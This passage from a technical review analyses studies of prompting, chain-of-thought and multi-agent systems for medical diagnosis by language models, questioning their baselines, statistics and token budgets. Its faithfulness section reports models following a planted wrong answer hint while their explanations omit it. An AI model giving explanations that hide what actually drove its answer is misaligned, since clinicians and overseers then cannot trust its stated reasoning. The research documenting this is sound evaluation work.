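A much simpler change, stating in the prompt that the cases came from a quiz, had a similar effect on the same model and quiz series. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 64.9% to 70.2%, while stating that the cases came from a primary care clinic lowered accuracy to 59.9%. Quiz cases tend to have unusual answers, so mentioning the quiz signals that rare diseases are more likely. A structured prompt and its baseline should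 therefore include the same information about where the cases come from.

### Checking a diagnosis of an oral lesion

Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 reasoning model, photographs and short histories of patients with mouth lesions. The correct diagnoses came from biopsies. The first prompt asked directly for three diagnoses with probabilities. The second asked the model to reason step by step silently and return the same kind of list. The third asked for a provisional diagnosis, a brief critique of it and then a final decision, as a doctor might reconsider a first impression.

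| Method | Correct first diagnosis | Correct diagnosis among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 49% | 70% |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 55% | 82% |
| Self-critique | 49% | 73% |
| Two human specialists, combined | 61% | 76% |

None of these differences was significant, but the published tests do not seem to use all 300 cases. A six-point lead on 300 cases means that the step-by-step prompt got 18 more right than the direct prompt. The test includes only six cases on which the prompts differed, with the step-by-step prompt doing better on four and the direct prompt on two. That net gain of two cases would equal six points if there were about 33 cases, and the paper's other paired comparisons fit the same number. If the percentages do describe 300 cases, the six-point gain might be significant, so the tests would need repeating before anyone could rely on the result.

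Two blinded pathologists also scored the lists, and those produced with step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.88 points higher on a 10-point scale than those from the direct prompt. Hassanein and colleagues interpret this as better explanation, but it is stronger evidence that the lists themselves improved, because the prompt told the model to hide its reasoning and the pathologists scored qualities such as correctness, breadth and use of probabilities.

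### Is it the clinical framework or the order of the answer?

A physician-style prompt usually both supplies a framework, such as a list of features to check, and makes the model reason before answering. *CardioLens* (2026), a benchmark built from the heart MRI scans of 585 patients at a Beijing hospital, includes an experiment that partly separates these two changes.

One question is which parts of the heart muscle show abnormal brightness, a possible sign of scarring. The framework's steps for this question are to identify the visible segments, check each one for brightness, trace how far the brightness extends, see whether it persists across images, and then choose an answer. The researchers tested four conditions on two open models.

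| Condition | MedGemma 4B: precision, recall, F1 | Gemma 4 31B: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 41.8, 67.4, 51.5 | 46.6, 57.9, 51.6 |
| Answer, then reasons, with framework | 37.8, 53.8, 44.2 | 52.4, 57.8, 55.0 |
| Answer, then reasons, no framework | 36.7, 56.5, 44.5 | 46.0, 52.0, 48.8 |
| Reasons, then answer, with framework | 48.3, 49.3, 48.8 | 47.2, 51.0, 49.0 |

When the answer came first, adding the framework raised Gemma's F1 by 6.2 points and made almost no difference to MedGemma's (second and third rows). With the framework in place, putting the reasoning before the answer raised MedGemma's F1 by 4.6 points and lowered Gemma's by 5.9 (second and fourth rows).

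Without a framework, asking for reasons after the answer lowered MedGemma's score by 7.1 points and Gemma's by 2.8. These reasons came too late to affect the answer, so either the request for them changed it or the longer output caused problems in reading it. Researchers comparing "reasoning" with "no reasoning" could easily mistake this drop for the effect of poor reasoning.

The main claim about reasoning in *CardioLens* is that reasoning prompts lowered F1 for four of five models, but in that experiment the models answered first and justified their answers afterwards. Only the last row of the table tests reasoning that could have shaped the answer. Compared with answering only, this kind of reasoning raised both models' precision but lowered their recall, so they made fewer false claims and missed more true findings. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error matters more to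 the clinic.

The design does not test a prompt that asks for reasons before the answer without giving a framework, or one that gives a framework without asking for written reasons. Adding both would show whether a framework helps more when the model reasons before it answers, and whether the model needs to write out its reasoning.

### Does the reasoning help the doctor who reads it?

A reasoning prompt's output might help a doctor decide when to trust the model's answer, even if the prompt does not make the model more accurate. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which included scans, and wrote the diagnosis in free text.

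The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI advice. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| Comparison | Difference in radiologists' accuracy | 95% interval |
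|---|---|---|
| Plain answer vs no advice | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential diagnosis vs no advice | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning vs no advice | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning vs plain answer | +7.2 points | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning vs differential diagnosis | +9.7 points | 3.2 to 16.3 |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored highest, but the advice they received was also more accurate. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the plain prompt and 65% with the differential diagnosis prompt. The difference between 80% and 75% is one case. One case is also worth five points of a radiologist's score, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point lead that radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning had over those who saw the plain answer.

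Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways, with conflicting results. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer. They then kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, accuracy was 77.6% without advice, 89.6% with a plain answer, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with a differential, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The percentages suggest that only about eight cases remained, too few to rule out a real benefit.

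The researchers think that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists to recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their data support this in comparison with a differential diagnosis, but not with a plain answer. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, 25–31% when it came as a plain answer, and 63–80% when it came first in a differential of five. They accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often with reasoning (91–94%) than with a plain answer (81–90%). Compared with a plain answer, the reasoning may therefore have increased trust in good advice without making bad advice easier to spot.

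A cleaner test would give every group the same diagnosis for each case and vary only the explanation. Half the diagnoses could be wrong, so that readers could not do well just by trusting the model.

### Reasoning written for a known answer

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, studied the quality of the reasoning separately from the answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the records of 200 fertility patients, along with the doctors' diagnosis and treatment plan, and had it write reasoning that led from the records to the diagnosis and plan. They hoped to use this reasoning as training data.

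The first of three prompts had no examples. The second had five randomly chosen examples with brief reasoning, four of them about standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The third had six examples with detailed reasoning, which physicians had picked to cover different treatments. Two senior fertility doctors rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Logic and clarity | Use of key information | Clinical accuracy |
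|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4.18 | 4.30 | 3.85 |
| Five random examples | 4.31 | 4.42 | 3.91 |
| Six selected examples | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.18 |

The selected examples did significantly better on all three measures. The random examples slightly improved logic and use of information, but not clinical accuracy. The selected examples were both more varied and more detailed, so the study cannot show which quality mattered.

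In one case, both partners carried the same harmful gene variant and needed genetic testing of their embryos. For this test, the clinic has to inject a single sperm into each egg to keep stray DNA out of the sample. When the prompt contained no examples or random ones, the model wrote that conventional IVF would do because the man's sperm was normal. That reasoning sounds sensible to a reader who does not know about the contamination risk.

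GPT-4o graded the same texts with the same criteria, but its scores did not reflect the differences the doctors saw. Every prompt averaged between 3.96 and 4.00 on every measure. Researchers who use a language model to judge clinical reasoning should first check that its scores separate good examples from bad ones.

The ratings show that a model can write well-rated reasoning for a conclusion it has been given, so a highly rated explanation is not evidence that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer. The ratings also do not show whether the reasoning would help a doctor make a decision.

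### Does the explanation show how the model reached its answer?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the answer. The hallucinations that Wu and colleagues counted in reasoning about patient records were false statements, but an explanation made up entirely of true statements can still be unfaithful if it leaves out the reason for the answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) therefore uses the term "expressed clinical reasoning" for what a reader can see and score. Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires an experiment that changes something and observes what happens to the answer.

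*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 MedQA questions. In the clearest one, the researchers added a hint to the question, such as "The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option in 74–85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

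The hint clearly caused many of these answers, so an explanation that cites only the patient's symptoms is unfaithful. A program searched for mentions of the hint and may have missed subtle ones, but the researchers' spot checks agreed with its results. The test covers the explanation shown to the user, not any hidden reasoning the models did first. An explicit hint is an unusual influence, although a doctor who writes "I think this is Graves' disease" in a prompt may have a similar effect.

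A second experiment is harder to interpret. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with a blank and asked the question again. They calculated

causal density = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*T*ᵢ) Σₜ 𝟙(answer to question *i* changes without quotation *t*),

where *N* is the number of questions and *T*ᵢ is the number of steps for question *i*. The result was about 10% for all three models, meaning that nine removals in ten left the answer unchanged.

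Afolabi and colleagues see this as a sign that many of the stated reasons were not the real ones. But exam cases usually contain several clues to the same disease. A doctor who diagnosed thyroiditis from a tender neck, a recent cold and low iodine uptake would probably reach the same diagnosis without knowing about the cold, and would still be right to cite it. Removing several clues together would be a better test.

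The paper also reports that removing steps helped more often than it harmed. It calculates this by subtracting the percentage of correct answers that removal made wrong from the percentage of wrong answers that it corrected, but there were far fewer wrong answers than correct ones. GPT-5 initially answered 92 questions correctly and eight incorrectly. If removal made 5% of the correct answers wrong and corrected 33% of the wrong ones, the paper's measure would favour removal by 28 points, although overall accuracy would fall by about two points. These figures are close to the published results for GPT-5, and average accuracy also fell slightly for the other two models.

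In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinical details in the question. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one example, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across 11 open models, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning.

That figure overstates the problem, because many of the edits did not matter medically. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. If a patient's new age has no bearing on the diagnosis, a sound explanation does not have to mention it. The mountain sickness example is more troubling because the model misread the question.

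Xu and colleagues also damaged the written reasoning and had the model continue from it. Accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the model could still read the question and solve it again. Similarly, in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing any one reasoning step changed fewer than 2% of answers to 486 medical questions. These results suggest that models often do not depend on individual written steps when answering exam questions. The results may not apply to clinical calculation, where CoT brought large gains.

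Unfaithful reasoning can still help a doctor to spot a wrong answer. When Savage and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's explanations, they found false logic in 65% of those that came with wrong answers and 18% of those that came with right ones. If the same rates held for a model that is right 78% of the time, then

P(wrong | false logic) = (0.22 × 0.65) / (0.22 × 0.65 + 0.78 × 0.18) = 50%.

If an explanation contained no false logic, the chance of a wrong answer would fall from 22% to about 11%. A doctor could therefore treat a visible error as a reason to look again, but about one in nine answers with sound-looking explanations would still be wrong. The doctor would also have to notice the error, which takes time and knowledge of the disease.

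## Which models gain from several agents or extra reasoning stages?

Physician-style prompts keep the reasoning within one or two model calls. A multi-agent system spreads it over many calls, with agents that act as different specialists, check a draft or vote on the answer. When You et al. tested seven models, the one with the highest score gained most from this, which does not support their conclusion that weaker models gain most. Most gains are also smaller when measured against the best simple prompt, and few studies allow that prompt as much computation as the agents use.

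### Testing a diagnosis by editing the case

The system of You and colleagues imitates a question that medical teachers ask trainees: would the diagnosis change if this finding were absent? It has six steps, all run on the same model:

1. A triage call reads the case and picks up to five specialists from a list of 43 roles.
2. Another call names the three most likely diagnoses. Each specialist then writes a short report on the case from the viewpoint of its field.
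3. For each candidate diagnosis, a specialist picks out a group of findings that supports it and edits only those. It can negate, delete, replace, weaken or intensify a finding, or insert a new one.
4. The model diagnoses the edited case, and the system measures how far its confidence has moved.
5. The specialists receive the most informative edits and discuss the case in rounds. An "independent clinician" joins them without making any edits.
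6. If at least 75% of the specialists agree, their diagnosis stands. If they still disagree after the last round, a judge call picks one of the three original candidates.

The judge therefore can't rescue a case in which the correct diagnosis was missing from the first list.

The measure in step 4 is the "counterfactual probability gap":

gap = |*P*(*d* | original case) − *P*(*d*′ | edited case)|,

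where *d* is the original diagnosis and *d*′ is the model's diagnosis after the edit. These can be different diseases, which makes the gap hard to interpret. Suppose the model diagnoses subacute thyroiditis in the thyroid case with a probability of 0.80. A specialist changes the iodine uptake from "almost none" to "high", and the model switches to Graves' disease with a probability of 0.75. The gap is only 0.05, although the edit reversed the diagnosis.

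The system partly corrects for this when selecting edits by also scoring how much the two diagnoses differ in meaning. But the problem can return in the discussion. In the paper's worked example, a man developed fluid in the lungs after a brain haemorrhage. Removing one group of findings changed the diagnosis, yet a specialist dismissed those findings because the gap was small.

### Do strong models gain less?

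The test used three free-text diagnosis sets: 80 emergency patients with one of four abdominal diseases; 100 published case reports, many of them about rare diseases; and 80 emergency visits with all kinds of complaints. The two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini, answered only about 50 cases from each set. Every model ran three times. The table shows average accuracy (%) over the three sets, and the last two columns show gains in percentage points.

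| Model | Zero-shot CoT | Best simple prompt | Best earlier agent system | New system | Gain over zero-shot CoT | Gain over best simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 25.8 | 35.4 (few-shot) | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B (April 2025) | 37.6 | 38.7 (self-consistency) | 36.6 | 40.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| m1 7B, medical (April 2025) | 34.6 | 35.2 (direct) | 33.1 | 36.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
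| MedReason 8B, medical (April 2025) | 24.4 | 27.3 (few-shot CoT) | 29.3 | 31.5 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B, medical (January 2026) | 34.5 | 36.5 (few-shot) | 33.3 | 40.9 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 48.7 | 51.1 (few-shot CoT) | 48.6 | 55.2 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 48.5 | 52.0 (few-shot, with or without CoT) | 58.1 | 62.1 | 13.6 | 10.1 |

Across all seven models, the zero-shot CoT score and the gain over it are practically uncorrelated (0.04). The claim that strong models gain less comes from the small models, where Llama and MedReason had the lowest zero-shot CoT scores and gained more than Qwen and m1. But MedGemma started level with m1 and gained almost three times as much, and GPT-5 mini gained slightly more than Llama from a much higher starting point.

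Six of the seven gains over the best simple prompt are between 1.5 and 4.4 points, and only GPT-5 mini's is larger. Training for reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen and m1 are also reasoning models and gained the least.

GPT-5 mini also scored 6.1 points higher with MDAgents, an earlier system that uses one agent or several depending on the difficulty of the case, than with its best simple prompt. More than half of the 10.1-point gain was therefore available without any edited cases. Among the other models, only MedReason did better with any of the three earlier systems in the study (MAC, MDAgents and MedAgents) than with its best simple prompt.

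The new system's lead over the best simple prompt isn't significant for any of the seven models in the paper's paired tests, not even for GPT-5 mini, where it is 10.1 points. Nine of the 35 comparisons with simple prompts were significant, including Llama's lead over zero-shot CoT. With so few cases, the tests could easily miss a real four-point gain. The new system also had the highest average for every model, which would be unlikely if it added nothing, although the seven results aren't independent because the models answered many of the same cases.

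### Why examples helped on one set and hurt on another

Few-shot prompting was a strong baseline for some models because of how the reference diagnoses were worded. The table shows accuracy with direct answering, then with five solved cases.

| Model | Four abdominal diseases | Published case reports | Emergency visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 → 71.3 | 17.3 → 17.7 | 10.5 → 17.1 |
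| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 → 69.2 | 25.3 → 23.3 | 17.5 → 20.0 |
| m1 7B | 67.5 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 13.7 | 18.0 → 19.2 |
| MedReason 8B | 48.4 → 47.5 | 17.3 → 8.0 | 10.9 → 14.6 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 67.9 → 68.8 | 18.0 → 15.3 | 16.3 → 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6 → 87.8 | 42.0 → 44.7 | 14.0 → 13.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.0 → 82.1 | 50.7 → 52.0 | 19.3 → 22.0 |

Six of the seven models did better on emergency visits when they were given solved examples. The reference diagnoses for these visits are often broad, such as "fever, unspecified fever cause". A model that names a specific infection may be more useful to a doctor, but its answer doesn't match the reference. Solved examples show the model how broad its answer should be. With few-shot CoT, the four-billion-parameter MedGemma model reached 26.7% on this set, the same as GPT-5 mini with the full multi-agent system.

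You et al. suggest that DeepSeek-R1 is poor at learning this from examples, because it scored 14.0% with few-shot CoT and 16.7% with zero-shot CoT. With only 50 cases, that difference amounts to between one and two patients per run, which is too few to support the claim.

Adding five example cases lowered the scores of four small models on the case reports, MedReason's most of all. The correct answer is a precise disease name, usually a different one for each report, so the examples give little information about it and may distract the model or draw it towards the diseases they mention. The two large models improved slightly, perhaps because they are better at following an example's format while ignoring its content.

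The abdominal set has only four possible answers: appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. Five examples could reveal most of that list, which may be why Llama gained 17 points. A hospital has no such list for a new patient, so part of this baseline's strength may come from the test itself. The multi-agent system scored higher without the list, which counts in its favour.

### What the edits and the discussion contribute

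You and colleagues tested their system with Llama on 30 of the published case reports, removing one part at a time. Removing case editing lowered accuracy from 43.3% (13 cases) to 23.3% (seven cases), the largest drop for any part. If editing had corrected six wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, the exact paired test would give *p* = 0.03. If it had corrected seven and made one wrong, *p* would be 0.07. Neither *p*-value is corrected for testing several parts.

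The 30 cases also look unusual. The full system got 13 of them right (43.3%), but it scored 22.7% on all 100 case reports. At that rate, a random 30 should contain about seven correct answers, and 13 would be very rare. The researchers used the same 30 cases to examine settings such as the number of edits, and accuracy peaked at the settings they had chosen. If they chose the settings on these cases, the system's score on them is too high, and so is the apparent contribution of the editing.

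Discussion seems to have mattered more for Llama than for DeepSeek-R1. Llama's specialists changed more diagnoses from wrong to right than from right to wrong. DeepSeek's changed their diagnosis only 7–8% of the time on the abdominal cases and case reports, and 22% of the time on emergency visits. Editing the evidence was also less informative for DeepSeek. When the diagnosis stayed the same, removing or changing its supporting evidence should have lowered the model's confidence. This happened in 85.3% of the case reports with Llama, but in only 50.4% with DeepSeek, which is about the rate expected by chance.

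This may be partly because the researchers could read Llama's probabilities directly but had to rely on probabilities generated as text for DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek's accuracy still improved, so its gain may come more from the additional calls than from the edits.

Two of the co-authors, both licensed physicians, compared the system's explanations with those from zero-shot CoT. They judged 12 pairs of explanations by Llama and m1 without knowing which method had produced them. In each pair, the two diagnoses were either both right or both wrong. The physicians had more confidence in the new system's explanation in 16 of the 24 judgements and in the zero-shot CoT explanation in four, with four ties. But they agreed on only half of the pairs, and they found factual errors in 37.5% of their assessments of the new system's explanations.

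### From MedAgents to MedAgentBoard

*MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these medical panels. For most questions, the model plays seven experts, five who analyze the question and two who analyze the answer options. A separate call merges their analyses into a report, and the experts vote on it. The model revises the report until every expert accepts it or five rounds have passed, then uses it to choose an answer.

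The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on nine sets of exam questions, sampling 300 per set. Self-consistency used five chains.

| Method | GPT-3.5, average | GPT-4, average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 67.8% | 80.6% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 58.3% | 80.8% |
| Zero-shot CoT with self-consistency | 70.9% | 83.0% |
| Few-shot CoT with self-consistency | 71.6% | 85.4% |
| MedAgents | 72.1% | 86.7% |

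The size of the gain depends on the baseline, as it does with Llama three years later. GPT-3.5 gains 13.8 points over zero-shot CoT but only 0.5 over few-shot CoT with a vote. For GPT-4, the stronger model, the gains are 5.9 and 1.3 points. Tang and colleagues stress that their system needs no worked examples, which helps when none are available. However, it makes at least 18 model calls for a question with seven experts, compared with five for few-shot CoT with a vote.

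Most of the accuracy gain came before the discussion began. In a separate test on MedQA, CoT scored 55%. Adding the expert analyses raised this to 62%, the merged report to 65% and the rounds of discussion to 67%. Dropping the least relevant expert from the panel raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.2%, so a larger panel wasn't always better.

In a broader comparison, *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested MedAgents and three other panels against single-model prompts and conventional methods. On MedQA, CoT with self-consistency scored highest, at 89.9%. Panels were competitive on some question sets but did not consistently beat the best single-model prompt. For questions about medical images and predictions from structured records, models trained for the task generally beat both panels and single-model prompts.

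Agents did help in one area, the automation of data analysis. Zhu and colleagues found that multi-agent systems completed more of the work, which includes extracting patient data, fitting a model, drawing charts and writing a report. This is plausible because a system can leave out any of these steps, while a multiple-choice question needs only one answer and so has less to divide among agents.

### When the model has to choose the tests

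Microsoft tested its diagnostic system on a harder task than diagnosing from a complete case description. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive consultations. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask questions and order tests, with a price for every visit and test. A second model holds the full case and releases only what the first one requests. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, the second model makes up a plausible result, so that a missing result can't serve as a clue.

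The MAI-DxO system has one model play five doctors. Together, they rank the three most likely diagnoses, choose tests that would distinguish between them, argue against the most likely one, veto low-value tests and check the output for errors. The baseline is a short prompt that explains how to order tests and ask questions.

| Method, with OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
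|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cost-conscious setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the cost-conscious setting, accuracy improves by four cases and the patient's bill falls by 69%. The short prompt instructed o3 to gather enough information but didn't mention cost. Adding one sentence asking it to avoid needless tests might have saved some of that money, but Nori and colleagues did not include such a prompt among their baselines.

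The researchers report that MAI-DxO improved the accuracy of models from several developers by an average of 11 points. o3 gained at most 6.9 points, which fits the idea that strong models benefit less, although it started at 78.6% and so also had less room to improve. The researchers attribute part of the overall gain to combining several responses. Comparing MAI-DxO with a vote over repeated runs of the short prompt would show how much of the gain came from the five simulated doctors.

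### A checking stage that brings in new knowledge

Frontier models from 2026 gained substantially from a system that added medical knowledge as well as extra steps. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) uses a profile of each disease, built from 2,563 respiratory guidelines and reference documents. Each profile lists the typical findings, the evidence against the disease, the conditions that mimic it, the essential tests, and what a doctor should settle before closing the case. When the model proposes pulmonary embolism, for example, VeriDx checks whether the model has ordered the right scan and considered other causes of breathlessness. VeriDx can then add a diagnosis or test, or remove a diagnosis that the evidence contradicts.

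The researchers tested it on 188 complex lung cases, revealed in three stages. The baseline was the same model working through the same stages without the checks. A language model graded each part of the work from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, including those for a version that kept the checking stage but removed the disease profiles.

| Part of the work | Baseline | Checks without profiles | Full VeriDx |
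|---|---|---|---|
| First list of diagnoses | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Revising the list after new results | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Choosing tests | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Treatment plan | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for the final diagnosis rose from 0.59 to 0.71, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.60 to 0.70. These gains are too large and consistent to be due to chance.

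GPT-5.5 lost most of its gain without the profiles, so an extra round of checking did little by itself. Supplying the formulas similarly helped with clinical calculation. The comparison still needs a baseline that puts the relevant profiles in a single prompt. If that prompt scored as well, the benefit would come from the guidelines and a hospital wouldn't need the verifier.

A higher score for choosing tests is partly built into the evaluation, because the verifier adds tests that guidelines require and the grader rewards plans that include them. The accuracy figures without VeriDx are hard to reconcile with the models' general ability. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, reached 56% in the staged test, while GPT-5.5 reached 30%. A grader that penalises long lists could produce this ranking, since Cao and Chen note that models often listed too many diagnoses.

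### Why the simple baseline needs an equal budget

A system that makes 30 calls has 30 chances to find the right answer. If the baseline makes only one call, the comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the extra attempts. Self-consistency is the natural control because it also uses more computation, but its calls don't communicate with each other.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent samples cost as many tokens as a debate. Let *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and let each agent read the other agents' latest messages from the second round on. With a prompt of *c* tokens and replies of *ℓ* tokens, the debate uses

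*KT*(*c* + *ℓ*) + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ*

tokens. One independent sample uses *c* + *ℓ*, so the equivalent number of samples is

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1) × *ℓ*/(*c* + *ℓ*).

For five agents, three rounds, a 1,000-token case and 250-token replies, this gives 15 + 40 × 0.2 = 23 samples. You et al. gave self-consistency three samples. Their system, with five specialists and three candidate diagnoses, has 15 combinations of specialist and diagnosis to edit in the first round alone, and the model then has to diagnose the edited cases again.

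A comparison can be informative even if the budgets don't match exactly. If a baseline with a smaller budget does as well as the agents, the comparison doesn't show that discussion helps. If the agents do better, the gain can be credited to the discussion only if the baseline had at least as large a budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies, mostly of general tasks. A multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat a baseline that combined several samples. In Choi and colleagues (2025), for instance, a single run averaged 67.0%, a five-agent debate 71.5% and a plain vote over five samples 74.7%. Six of the nine studies were designed to question such systems, so the proportions may not be typical of the field.

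A new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. On 250 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, debate scored 56.7%, while self-consistency with a similar number of tokens scored about 58.1%. The difference could be due to chance, but any advantage for debate was unlikely to exceed 3.5 percentage points. With debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. A doctor who takes agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often by debate.

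In theory, discussion should add little when every agent reads the same case, because the agents can't tell one another anything about the patient that the case doesn't already contain. Discussion may still help a model use that information, but so may more samples or a longer chain of thought. Splitting the information between agents doesn't solve this if one model could read all of it. In another of the experiments, five Llama agents that each saw part of the evidence reached 18.2% after debating, while a single call with all the evidence reached 92.5%.

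### What happens when medical studies count the tokens?

*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) applies a modified version of the MedAgents procedure to open-ended second opinions. Each of eight models from 2026 played up to five specialists on 190 published cases. The specialists wrote separate opinions, reviewed a joint report and revised it for up to five rounds. The team tuned a language model's instructions against physicians' ratings, then used that model to grade the results from 0 to 3.

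The final reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on every shared measure. Factual grounding rose from 1.74 to 2.39, but the quality of the differential diagnosis rose only from 2.74 to 2.77. The measure that includes agreement with the published diagnosis rose from 1.27 to 1.38. The grader's scores on that measure differed from physicians' by an average of 1.67 points on the three-point scale, so the 0.11-point rise is weak evidence of improvement.

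The process used about 107,000 tokens per case for free-form reports and 133,000 for structured ones. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline with an equal budget, so they can't separate the effect of discussion from that of extra attempts. Reports accepted after one round averaged 2.53 and those that took three or more averaged 2.44, so longer discussions weren't associated with better reports. Models that performed poorly may have had longer discussions, so this doesn't prove that the additional rounds did harm.

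The results also can't show which of the eight models gained most, because each model's published averages before and after the discussion cover different sets of measures.

Two medical studies from 2026 gave self-consistency a large computing budget, and the structured system outperformed it in both. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) presents CAMP, in which three specialists vote and another model call settles only the disputed diagnoses. With Llama 3.1 70B, self-consistency used about 19,000 tokens per clinical note and barely improved on a single call, which used 1,900. CAMP used 15,500 tokens and had the highest F1 score, 87.5. A simpler majority-voting method reached 85.8 with 6,300 tokens, less than half as many as CAMP.

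The paper attributes the weak result of self-consistency to every chain coming from the same prompt. If so, varying the prompt between samples could be an easy way to improve the baseline.

*ClinicalAgents* (2026) reports a wider margin with GPT-5.2. Its agent system averaged 0.511 with about 23,000 tokens per case, while self-consistency over seven runs averaged 0.458 and used more than four times as many tokens. Going from three runs to seven added only 0.001, so more runs would probably not have closed the gap. However, each run used a sequential pipeline of about 15,000 tokens, not an ordinary CoT prompt.

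These two results are the best medical evidence that a structured system can beat repeated sampling, but they conflict with the general results. In both cases, the developers of the winning system ran the comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that one general method led by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it but trailed by 2.4 in a later audit. In medicine, Zhu and colleagues compared a broad set of methods and found that plain voting did best on MedQA.

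Giving agents specialist roles is also a doubtful use of tokens. *MedMASLab* (2026) compared medical roles with a "general assistant" role in two multi-agent systems, using the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The medical roles greatly increased token use and did not necessarily improve the results.

Plain voting works poorly for free-text diagnosis, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends drawing independent samples and having one final call read them all and write the answer. For GPT-5 mini, this would mean giving the few-shot CoT samples the same total number of tokens as the counterfactual system and testing both on several hundred new cases. If the counterfactual system kept its 10.1-point lead, its specialists and their edited cases would explain it.

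## How can we tell that a model is near its ceiling?

When a strong model gains little from a new prompt, researchers often conclude that it is close to its ceiling. This can mean that the test leaves little room for a higher score, that the model already does what the prompt asks, or that the model lacks a fact it can't work out by reasoning.

The thyroid case can illustrate all three limits. The test is the limit if its answer key wrongly lists Graves' disease, because a model that correctly diagnoses thyroiditis loses the mark. The prompt is the limit if the model thinks about the iodine scan before answering, with or without an instruction to do so. Knowledge is the limit if the model never learned that an inflamed thyroid takes up little iodine.

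| What limits the score | Typical sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Strong models from different developers get similar scores and miss the same questions | Have physicians review the missed questions and the answer key |
| The prompt | A CoT instruction changes nothing, although the test has room left | Count the tokens the model generates without the instruction, then turn its reasoning off and compare |
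| The model's knowledge | Longer reasoning and repeated samples end in the same wrong answer | Put the missing fact in the prompt and see whether the answer changes |

A model can be near its prompting ceiling even when its score is low. On MedCalc-Bench, o3-mini stayed at about 34% with a chain-of-thought instruction because it was already reasoning. Missing formulas may also have kept its score low, since supplying them helped other models considerably.

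### Normalised gain depends on the assumed maximum

Normalised gain doesn't have to assume that a perfect score is possible. Its general form is

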